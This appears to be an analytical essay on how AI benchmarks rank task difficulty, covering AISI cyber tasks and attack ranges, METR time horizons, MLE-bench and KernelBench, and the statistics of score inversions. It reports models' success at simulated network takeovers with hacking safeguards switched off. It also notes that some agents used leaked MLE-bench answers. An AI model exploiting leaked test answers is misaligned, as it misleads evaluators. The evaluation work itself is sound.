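AISI calls these tasks "narrow" because each one tests a specific skill, such as reverse engineering, web exploitation or cryptography, in a self-contained setup. The tiers, which AISI calls difficulty levels, reflect the experience a person would need to solve the tasks. The table follows the definitions in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and shows how many tasks each tier has in a 70-task subset that AISI uses to compare new models with old ones.

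| Tier | Experience needed | Tasks in the subset |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | about 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

The full suite had 95 tasks when AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, and 96 by July. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 99% of attempts at practitioner tasks and 71.4% at expert tasks. On the expert tier, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%. These are average success rates over attempts, a stricter measure than OpenAI's pass@12.

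The Decoder does not give the number of tasks in the expert tier, but it can be inferred from the percentages. AISI's April results for the upper tiers used five attempts per task. If the later results did too, 21 is the only number of tasks up to 30 that could produce all four expert scores. Those scores would then represent 75, 72, 55 and 51 successes out of 105 attempts.

The standard error of GPT-5.5's expert score, which is based on 21 tasks, is at most 9.9 points by Miller's formula. It reaches that maximum if the model always solves some tasks and always fails the others. The practitioner score is 27.6 points higher than the expert score. Allowing for noise in both scores, the gap is about 2.7 standard errors, so a new sample of tasks would reverse the order of the two tiers well under 1% of the time. With only the subset's eight expert tasks, the chance of a reversal would be about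 4%.

The scores that AISI and The Decoder quote for weaker models show no inversions either. Older models could not have scored higher on the expert tier than on the one below it, because no model could complete an expert task before April 2025. GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 in all four tiers, so it was not unusually strong in the hard ones. But in April AISI published most of its scores only as points on charts, so there could be a small inversion among the weaker models that no quoted figure shows.

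### Unequal token budgets

The lower two tiers are harder to compare with the upper two. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, shows the technical non-expert and apprentice tiers in one chart and the practitioner and expert tiers in another. Models could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt on the tasks in the first chart and 50 million, 20 times as many, on the harder tasks in the second.

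A reader who overlooks the budgets can easily see higher scores on a harder tier. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* puts Mythos Preview at over 85% on apprentice tasks, presumably with the small budget. GPT-5.5, a model of similar ability, scored 99% on practitioner tasks, apparently with the large one. The apprentice tier is probably not the harder of the two. According to The Decoder, the leading models were all solving all the "basic" tasks by February 2026, which presumably refers to the lower tiers.

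Scores can depend heavily on how many tokens a model is allowed to use. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and the security company Irregular each reran some of their private tasks with much higher token limits than testers normally allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released around November 2025 gained more from the extra tokens than older ones.

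AISI found that success rates rise roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. For example, it describes a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points per doubling. At this rate, going from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million would add about 23 points, nearly as much as the gap between GPT-5.5's practitioner and expert scores. A tier where the model already solves nearly everything has no room for such a gain, so giving more tokens to the harder tier alone narrows the gap or reverses it.

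AISI warns that its samples were too small for precise success rates. It also warns that METR, an evaluation organisation, has results suggesting that large budgets don't always help in software engineering. A single attempt with the 50-million limit costs a manageable $10 or so on average, but the cost adds up over many tasks and repeated attempts.

Changing the token budget seems to affect comparisons between models less than comparisons between tiers. AISI matched open models with the closed models closest to them in ability, and got the same matches with 2.5 million tokens on the 70-task subset as with 50 million on the full suite.

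Mythos Preview's expert score also changed between two reports. AISI reported 73% in April, but The Decoder's account of the GPT-5.5 tests gives 68.6%, with no explanation of the difference. If the tier had 21 tasks both times, the model went from 77 successes to 72. A fresh set of attempts could easily produce a change of that size, as could a repair to one task if the model had solved it in all five attempts before the repair and failed all five after. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, but that version was stronger, so it is unlikely to explain the lower score.

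The change determines which model ranks first, because GPT-5.5's 71.4% is below the earlier figure and above the later one. The Decoder notes that the gap between the two models, three successes out of 105, is within the margin of error.

### Human time as a continuous scale

Tiers can separate tasks that are nearly alike, and a task requiring three years' experience could go in either of two AISI tiers. In March 2025, METR introduced an alternative that measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. METR then finds the task length at which a model starts to fail, which it calls the model's time horizon.

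The calculation, as METR (2026) sets it out in a post on its modelling assumptions, begins with an estimate of the human time t for every task. The model then attempts each task several times, and a computer fits a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s).

The fit chooses the two numbers h and s that make the observed successes and failures most likely. At t = h the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope s describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

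t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/s).

For p = 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4. The table applies the formula to two hypothetical models, each with a 50% horizon of two hours.

| Human time | Success with s = 1 | Success with s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 33% |
| 32 hours | 6% | 20% |

The first model's 80% horizon is 30 minutes and the second's is 7.5 minutes. The second model is less reliable on short tasks but more reliable on long ones. The 50% horizon alone would not show this difference.

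METR's current version, 1.1, keeps the original method and applies it to a larger suite of 228 tasks in about 80 families. The tasks take people from a second to more than 20 hours. Each task in a large family counts for less, so that 20 similar problems don't dominate the fit. To estimate uncertainty, METR resamples families, then tasks within families, then attempts. Its intervals therefore include task-sampling noise, which OpenAI's bootstrap leaves out, and they often extend a factor of two in each direction.

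AISI applied the same idea to its narrow tasks in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). AISI prefers the 80% horizon and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Its 50% horizon would be 64 minutes if its slope were 1, but over four hours if its slope were 0.5, so an 80% horizon from one organisation is not directly comparable with a 50% horizon from another.

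In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded that trend. The estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single earlier model is left out.

### Where the human times come from

AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. METR has timings for most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Its participants are skilled professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, but they start each task without background knowledge. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to new hires or freelancers and says that their times probably overstate how long an expert would need.

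METR calculated that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. A task estimated at two hours could therefore plausibly take half an hour or eight hours. The longest recorded times are especially likely to be overestimates, because an upward error can put a task among the longest. That would inflate the horizons of the strongest models. METR's rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

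ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through to the final results, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that scales all the human times equally changes every model's horizon by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the growth rate.

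Hacking competitions are an easier source of human times. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) took 40 professional-level CTF tasks from four competitions and recorded each task's first-solve time, which is how long the first human team took to solve it. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The models of 2024 had some success on 73% of tasks with first-solve times of up to 11 minutes, but without hints they solved none with longer times.

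Researchers can also use first-solve times to compare difficulty labels from different benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues judged a task with the highest difficulty rating in the NYU CTF Dataset, a university-level collection, to be comparable to a Cybench task with a first-solve time of 45 minutes, which is well below the top of Cybench's range.

But a first-solve time is the time of the fastest team in a competition, whose members may work on several problems at once, so it is a weaker guide to how long a typical expert would take. Peters (2025) applied METR's method to five sets of security tasks, using first-solve times for Cybench and as a reference for estimating other CTF times. The best models had a 50% horizon of about six minutes, compared with about an hour in METR's software tests. Peters agreed with a commenter that using winning teams' times could explain a significant part of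 the difference. A six-minute horizon based on the fastest teams' times may not indicate less ability than a half-hour horizon based on ordinary times.

### How a time scale can mislead

The time a task takes humans does not cleanly separate the tasks a model can solve from those it can't. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, and METR looked at its results on tasks of about that length, from 90 minutes to 3 hours. GPT-5 always solved around a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Assuming an overall success rate of 50%, at least two thirds of the variance in Miller's formula lies between tasks, and more attempts at each task cannot remove that part.

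The fitted curve also hides inversions, because with a positive slope it always gives longer tasks a lower chance of success. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. Difficulty for the models barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but outside that range it rose almost linearly with the logarithm of time. Two tiers within the flat range would have nearly equal true success rates, so the "harder" one would often score higher by chance. For the same reason, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

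A few results can distort the whole curve. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on about 60% of tasks of one to two hours but had a 50% horizon of only 59 minutes. Its failure on every task between two and four hours lowered the curve. The critique objects to drawing large conclusions about AI progress from the 14 samples in this part of the scale.

Failures on very easy tasks have the opposite effect. As an experiment, METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded every time on tasks under 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on trivial tasks had made the original curve shallow, which kept it high for long tasks. Without those failures, the curve fell more steeply. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

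The mix of tasks also remains a problem. When METR removed the tasks that are public, about 15% of the total, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon dropped from just under 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of the change came from five machine-learning research tasks that involve optimising a result, which Opus 4.6 is unusually good at. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR concluded from the drop that a handful of tasks can matter a lot, and it regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty in its results.

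The scale has the fewest tasks at the top, where they are most needed to measure the strongest models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimate for an early version of Mythos Preview as at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and counts only five tasks of 16 hours or longer in the suite. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They add in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and the update includes new diagnostics for time horizons.

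AISI has the same difficulty. Its suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, with few human timings for them, and the longest takes 12 hours. AISI reports that Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five in every attempt with the limit, and the sixth in every attempt once AISI removed it. If a model never fails the longest tasks, AISI cannot tell at what task length its success would fall to 80%. AISI could not calculate a horizon at all without the limit, so the limit is partly there to make the models fail often enough to measure one.

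These results seem to conflict with the skill tiers, because GPT-5.5 failed more than a quarter of its attempts at expert tasks but none of its attempts at the longest tasks when it had enough tokens. Either the expert tasks it failed take people less than eight hours, or AISI did not include them in the time-horizon calculation. If they were included, sorting the suite by time produces an inversion, with GPT-5.5 scoring 100% on tasks of eight hours or more and at most about 93% on shorter ones. That difference could easily be chance, since a model that always solves 93% of tasks and always fails the rest will solve all of six randomly chosen tasks about two times in three.

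### Difficulty inferred from the models

Item response theory, the method Kordi and colleagues used to rank questions, is closely related to METR's. The version that Peters describes adds a slope s to the formula given earlier, so a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty β with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−s(θ − β))).

Replacing β with the logarithm of human time and θ with the logarithm of the time horizon turns this into METR's formula. But METR fixes β in advance from human times, while item response theory estimates it from which models solved which tasks.

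With this method, nobody needs to pay experts to spend days on a task. Tasks that are slow for people but easy for models also get a low difficulty, which is appropriate if the aim is to predict the next model's performance. Fithian combined item response theory with the flexible curve, and the resulting horizons predicted held-out results better than the standard horizons did.

But difficulties inferred from models cannot independently confirm that the tasks are in the right order. If most models fail a task, the method rates it as hard, even if the cause is a broken grader. If a tester sorts tasks into tiers this way and then scores the same models on them, the hard tier will have the lower average almost by construction. Testing new models, as Kordi and colleagues did, shows whether the order carries over to them, but the new models may share the old ones' weaknesses, and the broken grader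 will fail them too. Human time is a noisier measure, but it comes from outside the models. Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes was visible only because two separate measures could be compared.

### The two cyber ranges

AISI's cyber ranges require a model to combine many hacking skills in one long attack. "The Last Ones" simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system and has seven steps.

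| Model | Reported | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | not solved |
| GPT-5.5 | spring 2026 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | not solved |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, before reaching the industrial part. GPT-5.5 got stuck at the same stage. AISI pointed out that the result was therefore little evidence of how well a model can attack industrial equipment, which is the skill the range was built to test.

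Counting steps, as GAIA does to sort its questions, would have ranked the two ranges in the wrong order for these models, since the 32-step range was the first to be completed. The steps evidently differ in difficulty. If every step within a range were equally hard and independent of the others, the newer version of Mythos Preview would have needed a 98% chance of success per step to complete The Last Ones six times in ten, and 84% per step to complete Cooling Tower three times in ten.

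Luck can also affect results based on only ten attempts. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, the newer one would still lead by at least three successes about 13% of the time. Its three successes on Cooling Tower, where the earlier version had none, make it more likely that the newer version is better. AISI treats comparisons on its ranges as weaker evidence than those on the narrow tasks, because it has so few ranges. It also notes that one can't tell from the completed steps whether a stalled model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

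AISI has since built harder ranges. One of them, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike it, no route that its designers deliberately left open. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their safeguards against hacking switched off, solved the range in every completed attempt, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports 12 successes in 12 attempts for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra, because an infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth attempt. Random variation between attempts cannot explain such a large difference between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol. However, all the attempts were on a single network, so they don't show how often the Astra models would succeed against other networks with similar defences.

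## MLE-bench: machine-learning competitions sorted by hours of work

MLE-bench, like METR's and AISI's time scales, sorts tasks by how long they would take a person. It has only three tiers, based on rough estimates, and several of the weaker agents score higher on the hardest tier than on the middle one.

The tasks are past competitions from Kaggle, a website where teams compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. OpenAI started with 5,673 completed competitions, left out the less carefully vetted community ones, screened the remaining 586 by hand and kept 75. An agent gets the competition's description and data and normally has 24 hours to write code, train a model and submit a file of predictions. The grader compares the predictions with the original competition's human leaderboard. An attempt succeeds if it would have earned at least a bronze medal, and the benchmark's score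 is the share of attempts that succeed.

OpenAI set the tiers, which it calls complexity levels, by estimating how long an experienced machine-learning engineer would need to produce "a sensible solution", excluding model training time. The low tier (under 2 hours) has 22 competitions, the medium tier (2 to 10 hours) has 38, and the high tier (over 10 hours) has 15.

### Eight inversions on the leaderboard

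*ScienceFlow* (2026), a paper by a Huawei team about an agent of the same name, reproduces the official leaderboard, listing 28 entries. Eight of them scored higher on the high tier than on the medium tier, and none of the eight is in the top 14 overall. A copy of the leaderboard from April 2026 has 26 entries, including the same eight, none of which is in the top 12.

| Agent | Model | Low | Medium | High |
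|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-STAR-Pro-1.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.67% | 25.44% | 31.11% |
| R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 68.18% | 21.05% | 22.22% |
| R&D-Agent | o3 and GPT-4.1 | 51.52% | 19.30% | 26.67% |
| ML-Master | DeepSeek-R1 | 48.48% | 20.18% | 24.44% |
| R&D-Agent | o1-preview | 48.18% | 8.95% | 18.67% |
| AIDE | o1-preview | 35.91% | 8.45% | 11.67% |
| AIDE | GPT-4o | 18.55% | 3.06% | 8.15% |
| OpenHands | GPT-4o | 12.12% | 1.75% | 2.22% |

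The low tier has the highest score in every entry, so any reversal is between the medium and high tiers. This reversal already appeared in the benchmark's original paper, where OpenAI reported that AIDE with o1-preview scored 8.8% on the medium tier and 10.0% on the high tier, while AIDE with GPT-4o scored 3.2% and 5.6%.

Some of the inversions are tiny. The OpenHands percentages correspond to two medals in 114 medium attempts and one in 45 high attempts, so there would be no inversion without the single high-tier medal.

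### Two standard errors for the same result

R&D-Agent with o1-preview has the largest inversion. The leaderboard lists its scores as 8.95% ± 1.05 on the medium tier and 18.67% ± 1.33 on the high tier, where ± gives the standard error over repeated sweeps (a sweep is one attempt at every competition). The percentages are consistent with five sweeps, in which it would have won 17 medals in 190 medium-tier attempts and 14 in 75 high-tier attempts.

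By the published errors, the standard error of the gap is

√(1.05² + 1.33²) = 1.69 points.

The gap is 9.72 points, or 5.7 standard errors, so if the same agent tried the same 53 competitions again, the high tier would almost certainly score higher again.

It does not show that the agent would do better on other competitions that take an engineer more than ten hours. For that claim the competitions themselves are the sample, and there are only 38 and 15 of them. Using the one-attempt variance m(1 − m)/n from Miller's formula as a ceiling, the variance of the gap is

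0.0895 × 0.9105/38 + 0.1867 × 0.8133/15 = 0.0021 + 0.0101 = 0.0123 (before rounding),

which gives a standard error of 11.1 points. The same inversion is now only 0.88 standard errors. If the two tiers were equally hard for this agent, a lead this large for the high tier would appear nearly one time in five.

Five attempts per competition hardly change this. The published error over sweeps estimates only attempt noise, so its square estimates the attempt-noise term, W/(n × r). For the high tier this gives W = 0.0133² × 15 × 5 = 0.013, out of a total variance of 0.152, so about 91% of the variance is between competitions. Repeating the calculation for the medium tier and adding the two lowers the standard error of the gap from 11.1 points to about 10.5.

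The normal approximation is rough with so few medals, but a simple count gives a similar answer. Suppose the agent can reliably win three competitions in each of the two tiers. If those six were spread at random among the 53 competitions, three or more would fall in the high tier 21% of the time.

The next table gives both calculations for all eight entries.

| Agent and model | Gap | In standard errors over sweeps | In standard errors over competitions |
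|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-STAR-Pro-1.0, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.7 points | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| R&D-Agent, GPT-5 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| R&D-Agent, o3 and GPT-4.1 | 7.4 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| ML-Master, DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| R&D-Agent, o1-preview | 9.7 | 5.7 | 0.9 |
| AIDE, o1-preview | 3.2 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| AIDE, GPT-4o | 5.1 | 5.6 | 0.7 |
| OpenHands, GPT-4o | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The smaller errors are appropriate for claims about these competitions alone. But OpenAI proposes the benchmark as a measure of autonomy for safety frameworks, which requires generalizing well beyond 15 old competitions.

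### Why some errors are exactly zero

The high tier has 15 competitions, each worth 6.7 points, so the score for a single sweep is always a multiple of 6.7. Most teams submit three sweeps. The standard error is zero if all three win the same number of high-tier medals, and 2.22 if one sweep wins one medal more or fewer than the other two. Ten of the 28 entries have a standard error of ±0.00, and another fourteen have ±2.22.

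R&D-Agent with o3 and GPT-4.1, for example, scored 26.67 ± 0.00, which means it won four medals in each sweep, though not necessarily in the same four competitions. With a fresh set of 15 competitions, the standard error of that score would be about 11 points.

Huawei's results for single competitions show that a small reported error can be misleading. ScienceFlow scored 44.44 ± 2.22 on the high tier. It won no medals in eight of the competitions and 20 out of a possible 21 in the other seven. Its score therefore barely varies between sweeps, but its standard error across competitions is 12.8 points.

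### One set of competitions behind every inversion

The eight inversions are not independent evidence, because every agent faced the same 53 medium and high competitions. Winning an easy high-tier competition adds 6.7 points to an agent's high-tier score, but the same win would add only 2.6 points in the medium tier. The agents are also related, since R&D-Agent accounts for three of the eight inversions and AIDE for two, while two entries use o1-preview and two use GPT-4o.

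A single label can matter a great deal. Suppose OpenAI had put one of the high-tier competitions in the medium tier, and that R&D-Agent with o1-preview won it in every sweep. The agent's averages would change from 3.4 medals in 38 medium competitions and 2.8 in 15 high ones to 4.4 in 39 and 1.8 in 14, and the gap would shrink from 9.7 points to 1.6. On the same assumption, five of the other inversions would disappear and R&D-Agent with o3 and GPT-4.1 would be level to within a tenth of a point. (OpenHands won too few medals for the exercise to make sense.)

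*MARS* (2026) reports two more inversions, from a controlled comparison in which all the agents had the same hardware. AIRA-dojo scored 16.7% on the medium tier and 20.0% on the high tier with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 29.8% and 31.1% with Gemini 3 Pro. AIDE scored higher on the medium tier with both models, although on the leaderboard it scored higher on the high tier with o1-preview and GPT-4o. So the agent program alone does not determine whether the inversion appears. These results also come from the same competitions, so they add little evidence about high-complexity work in general.

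The stronger agents do not show this inversion, because their gains come mostly from the medium tier. R&D-Agent with o1-preview averaged 3.4 medium medals and 2.8 high ones per sweep, while ScienceFlow averages 28.3 and 6.7. The high tier plausibly contains a few competitions where even weak agents can win medals and a larger group where almost no agent has.

Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026), in *Praxist*, report some of the highest scores so far. With Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code won medals in 76.3% of medium competitions and 53.3% of high ones. Their own agent, Praxist, reached 81.6% and 60.0%. Each result comes from one sweep. For each competition, they took Praxist's highest-scoring graded attempt that passed an integrity check, so its scores are closer to pass@k with a large k than to the leaderboard's averages.

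Both agents score lower on harder tiers, as expected, but the gaps are again uncertain. Praxist's 21.6-point gap is about 1.5 standard errors, calculated across competitions, and ScienceFlow's 30-point gap is about 2.1. The evidence that the high tier is harder for strong agents is somewhat better than the evidence that it was easier for weak ones.

### A medal is relative to the human field

Chance is enough to explain the inversions, but there may also be real reasons why the high tier is easier to score on than its label suggests. One possible reason is that an agent only has to beat most of the people who entered a competition, not solve it in an absolute sense.

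OpenAI copied Kaggle's medal rules, which depend on the number of teams. Bronze goes to the top 40% in competitions with fewer than 250 teams, to the top 100 teams in those with 250 to 999, and to the top 10% in larger ones. If competitions that take longer to code attract fewer teams, a larger share of their teams would win medals. But those teams may also be stronger, which would make medals harder to win. Comparing the number of teams in each tier would show whether the longer competitions attracted fewer teams, but not whether those teams were stronger.

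Some of the "low" competitions have very strict medal cut-offs, several of which *MLZero* (2025) lists. In one, on identifying cacti in aerial photographs, the median human score was 0.9991 and a bronze medal requires a perfect 1.0000. In another, on dog breeds, the median error was 0.4721 and bronze requires 0.0460. ScienceFlow's error of 0.3525 was better than the median but did not earn a medal.

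By contrast, entrants in a high-tier competition on brain tumours had to predict a genetic feature of the tumour from scans. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking of patients scores 1. Praxist won gold with 0.6588. The problem is hard enough that almost nobody did well, so a modest improvement on guessing is enough for a medal.

Some of that improvement could be luck. By default, OpenAI holds out a tenth of the original training data for grading, which here means about 59 patients. If the two kinds of tumour are about equally common, random predictions would score above 0.6588 roughly once in 55 tries, so an agent that can choose among many graded attempts has a real chance of getting a gold by luck. OpenAI acknowledges that differences like the new test data make comparisons with the human results "not apples-to-apples".

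The medal thresholds are also based on human entries from the time of each competition, while agents can use newer methods. OpenAI set its complexity labels from the point of view of an engineer today, but it could not update the human entries. In ScienceFlow's results, the agent won a medal in six of the eight high-tier competitions dated 2021 or earlier and in one of the seven dated 2022 or later. That split was chosen after seeing the data, so it is weak evidence, but OpenAI saw a similar decline after 2022 in its first results. Age can't explain why the high tier scores higher, though, because it should favour the low tier. Fourteen of the 22 low-tier competitions date from 2018 or earlier, and none of the high-tier ones do.

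All-or-nothing medals also make results from small sets of competitions noisier. *MLE-World* (2026) analyses 306 submissions on 17 tasks. One task produced 17 of the 31 gold medals, and nine tasks produced no medals. One agent had twice another's gold rate but submitted valid solutions less often and ranked about ten percentile points lower on average against the human field. The paper therefore bases its conclusions on the average percentile, which gives credit for progress short of a medal. The average percentile better measures an agent's work on a given competition, but the high tier still has only 15 competitions.

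### Leaks and damaged data

The benchmark's maintainers list faults in 11 of the 75 competitions. They have postponed the repairs to a second version so that existing leaderboard entries stay comparable.

| Tier | Answers leak | Faulty data or setup | Crowded leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | pizza requests | catheter X-rays | toxic comments, two "tabular playground" competitions |
| Medium | gesture recognition, kidney images | speech commands, neutrinos, molecular coupling | none |
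| High | smartphone positioning | none | none |

Leaks could raise the high tier's score, but they are spread too evenly across the two tiers to explain much. An agent that exploited all of them would gain at most 5.3 points on the medium tier and 6.7 on the high one. An agent that found only the smartphone leak would gain more on the high tier relative to the medium one, but ScienceFlow never won a medal in that competition. In the April copy of the leaderboard, the maintainers mark two entries whose developers disclosed using leaked answers, and neither is inverted. Others may have used leaks without saying so.

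The faulty data are a more promising explanation, since three of the four cases are in the medium tier and none is in the high tier. If an agent would always have won a medal in those three competitions but always failed because of the faults, its medium score would be 7.9 points too low. Seven of the eight inversions are smaller than that. With those points added back, R&D-Agent with o1-preview would still score lower on the medium tier (16.8%) than on the high tier (18.7%).

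That assumption is extreme. ScienceFlow ran the speech competition with a corrected setup and won a medal, but it won none in the other two, so weaker agents probably wouldn't have won medals in those anyway. Claude Code won silver in the neutrino competition, so the fault there doesn't rule out a medal. A loss of one competition, or 2.6 points, seems more realistic. Only two of the eight gaps are smaller than that.

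Memorised solutions could also inflate scores. OpenAI tested this by rewriting all 75 descriptions so that GPT-4o would be less likely to recognise the competitions. GPT-4o scored 8.4% overall with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. This suggests that memorisation did not noticeably inflate its score, although OpenAI warns that the result guarantees nothing about later models.

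### Coding time and the difficulty of winning

OpenAI's tier label estimates how long an engineer needs to produce a sensible solution, while the score depends on whether the solution beats other people's. A competition that takes a lot of code to enter can still have weak competitors, and one that takes an hour to enter can take months to win.

Huawei recorded how long ScienceFlow took to reach its first medal in each competition where it won one.

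| Tier | Competitions with a medal | Median time to first medal |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 18 of 22 | 1.5 hours |
| Medium | 29 of 38 | 6.1 hours |
| High | 7 of 15 | 1.4 hours |

The winnable high-tier competitions were about as quick as the low-tier ones. The fastest of all 75 was a high-tier competition on the stability of mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, where the agent reached a medal-winning result in 0.07 hours, or about four minutes. The other six winnable high-tier competitions were on detecting objects in 3D for self-driving cars, identifying wildlife in camera-trap pictures, detecting contact between American football players, predicting volcanic eruptions, classifying brain tumours, and finding abnormalities in chest X-rays. The medals that caused the inversions may well have come from these seven, but the records are for a much stronger agent. R&D-Agent's public grading reports would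 show which competitions it won.

These times also suggest how a time limit could cause an inversion. ScienceFlow's average time to a first medal was under four hours in 12 of the 38 medium-tier competitions (32%) and 6 of the 15 high-tier ones (40%). After a full day, it scores 30 points higher on the medium tier than on the high tier, but after four hours it would score higher on the high tier. A weaker agent that stops making progress early may show a similar inversion.

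On the leaderboard, three of the six entries with a 12-hour limit are inverted, compared with five of the 21 with the standard 24 hours. The difference is in the expected direction, but there are too few entries to conclude anything.

*EurekAgent* (2026) re-sorts the 22 low-tier competitions into easy, medium and hard by how often earlier agents won medals, rather than by hours of work. This is closer to what a tester wants to know, but like every difficulty scale inferred from models, it doesn't distinguish a hard competition from a broken one.

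### Why the lite version cannot stand in for the whole

Running all 75 competitions at 24 hours each takes 1,800 hours of GPU time, so OpenAI also offers MLE-bench Lite, which consists of the low tier alone and has 158 GB of data instead of 3.3 TB. Many papers report results only on Lite. For example, *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) reports an improvement from 39.6% to 47.7% on it. Lite is a reasonable choice for comparing variants of one agent with less compute.

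A system's low-tier score is a poor guide to its score on the full benchmark. R&D-Agent with GPT-5 and an agent called Leeroo both scored 68.18% on the low tier, but on the medium tier Leeroo scored 44.74% and R&D-Agent scored 21.05%. At the top of Huawei's table, six systems have the same low-tier score of 80.30%, but their scores on all 75 competitions range from 61.33% to 70.22%. Nearly all of that difference comes from the medium tier.

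The low tier also contains five of the 11 faulty competitions, including all three with crowded leaderboards, where a tiny change in score decides whether an agent wins a medal. In the toxic-comments competition, bronze requires a score of 0.9864 and gold requires 0.9874, and ScienceFlow averaged 0.9865.

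## KernelBench: when an inversion is not caused by chance

On MLE-bench, chance is enough to explain why some agents score higher on the hardest tier than on the middle one. The inversion on KernelBench, a test of writing fast code for graphics processors (GPUs), is too large to be explained by chance. It comes from the scoring, which is relative, as it is for medals on MLE-bench. The model's program has to run faster than existing software, and that software is hardest to beat in the tier labelled easiest.

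*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 250 tasks. Each task gives the model neural network code written in PyTorch, a widely used programming library. The model must write a faster version with the same output, using kernels, small programs that run on the GPU. The tasks are in three tiers, called levels in the benchmark. Tier 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication, tier 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, and tier 3 has 50 whole architectures, such as the image classifier AlexNet.

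The score is called fast_p:

fast_p = (tasks with a correct program and a speedup greater than p) / (all tasks),

where the speedup is the baseline's running time divided by the program's. Most papers report fast_1, the share of tasks with a program that is both correct and faster than the baseline. Setting p to 0 gives the share that are correct at any speed.

### The original results

In February 2025, Ouyang and colleagues gave seven models one attempt at each task. The baseline was PyTorch in its ordinary "eager" mode, which runs operations one at a time.

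| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 12% | 36% | 2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 10% | 24% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10% | 7% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6% | 4% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3% | 0% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3% | 0% | 0% |

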